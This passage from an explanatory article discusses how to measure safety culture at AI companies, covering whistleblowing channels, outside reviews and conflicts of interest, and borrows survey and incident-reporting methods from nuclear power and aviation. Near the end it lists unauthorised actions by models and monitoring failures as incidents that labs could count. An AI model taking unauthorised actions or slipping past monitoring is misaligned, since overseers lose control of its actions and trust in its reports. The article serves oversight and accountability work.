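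The reviewers relied mainly on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so the index measures what companies publish and promise better than how their employees behave. A company could score badly because it is secretive, even if it is careful, or score well for a long time with excellent policies that it ignores. Whistleblowing is only one part of the governance grade. The institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so it may favour stricter standards than other assessors would, though it applies the same ones to every company. The grades are a year old and predate both Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause and OpenAI's pauses in training.

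The reviewers look for whistleblowing policies, among other documents. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Outsiders can check a published policy to see whom employees can approach, whether it covers contractors and what happens to a report, but they can't tell from it whether anyone trusts the system.

Figures on how staff use the system would be more informative. Companies could publish how many reports they received, what share were anonymous, how long each took to resolve and how often one changed a decision. SB 53 requires the channel but doesn't require companies to publish these figures. The number of reports can be hard to interpret. A company that receives none in a year may have no problems, or its employees may be too afraid to report them. A rise in reports can be a good sign if a company has just made reporting safer.

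### Reviews by outsiders with access

An outsider with access to internal records can compare what a company tells the public with what its staff know. METR did this and found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. No survey or retention figure could have revealed that. But METR was studying research progress and risk, not whether staff felt able to object.

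Reviewers may also be too close to the people they review. An essay by Ian Duncan, published in Chinese by Huxiu, argues that the assessors and the assessed in AI safety belong to the same core circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. He wants compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication and external supervision. The number is hard to verify, but the concern is reasonable given METR's ties to Anthropic. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove many of the people best able to understand the evidence, so disclosure and a second reviewer from another field may be more practical.

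In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Comparing labs can show which has the strongest safety culture, but not whether that culture is adequate.

### What aviation and nuclear power do

Older industries have tried to measure whether culture is good enough by comparing what workers report with what goes wrong. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (2014), Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes compared survey answers from 2,876 workers at almost every US nuclear plant with each plant's safety record. Plants with better survey scores tended to have better safety records at the time, though the evidence about later performance was weaker. The study can't show that culture caused the difference, since workers at a plant with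 recent problems may rate its culture lower because of them.

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress required an expert review of the company's safety culture. The review shows the value of combining several methods, because the documents alone would have given a better impression of the company. The panel examined more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, and interviewed over 250 people. In February 2024 it reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture, and found that some employees doubted the company's reporting system would protect them from retaliation.

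US aviation also has a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. Because NASA can't fine or dismiss anyone, workers have less reason to fear reporting to it.

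An equivalent survey for AI companies would need to use the same questions at every lab, so that answers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI could be compared. An independent body would have to run it, include contractors, publish response rates and withhold results for teams so small that individuals could be identified. Staff would find it harder to give vague, loyal answers to questions about behaviour, such as whether someone had skipped a required test to meet a deadline, than to "Does your company take safety seriously?"

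Researchers would also need a safety record to compare with the survey answers. Nuclear plant operators count unplanned shutdowns. AI companies have no agreed list of events to count, but they could include unauthorised actions by models, monitoring failures and releases that went ahead before safety tests were complete. But there are only about half a dozen frontier labs, too few for a convincing statistical comparison. Researchers could learn more by comparing teams within each lab and following them for several years.

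Employees who own shares could lose a lot of money if a bad result were published, a problem few nuclear plants have to the same degree. One person's answers would barely change the result, but a whole team might feel pressure to be positive. Publishing results a year late could reduce that pressure, provided the board and a regulator saw them immediately.
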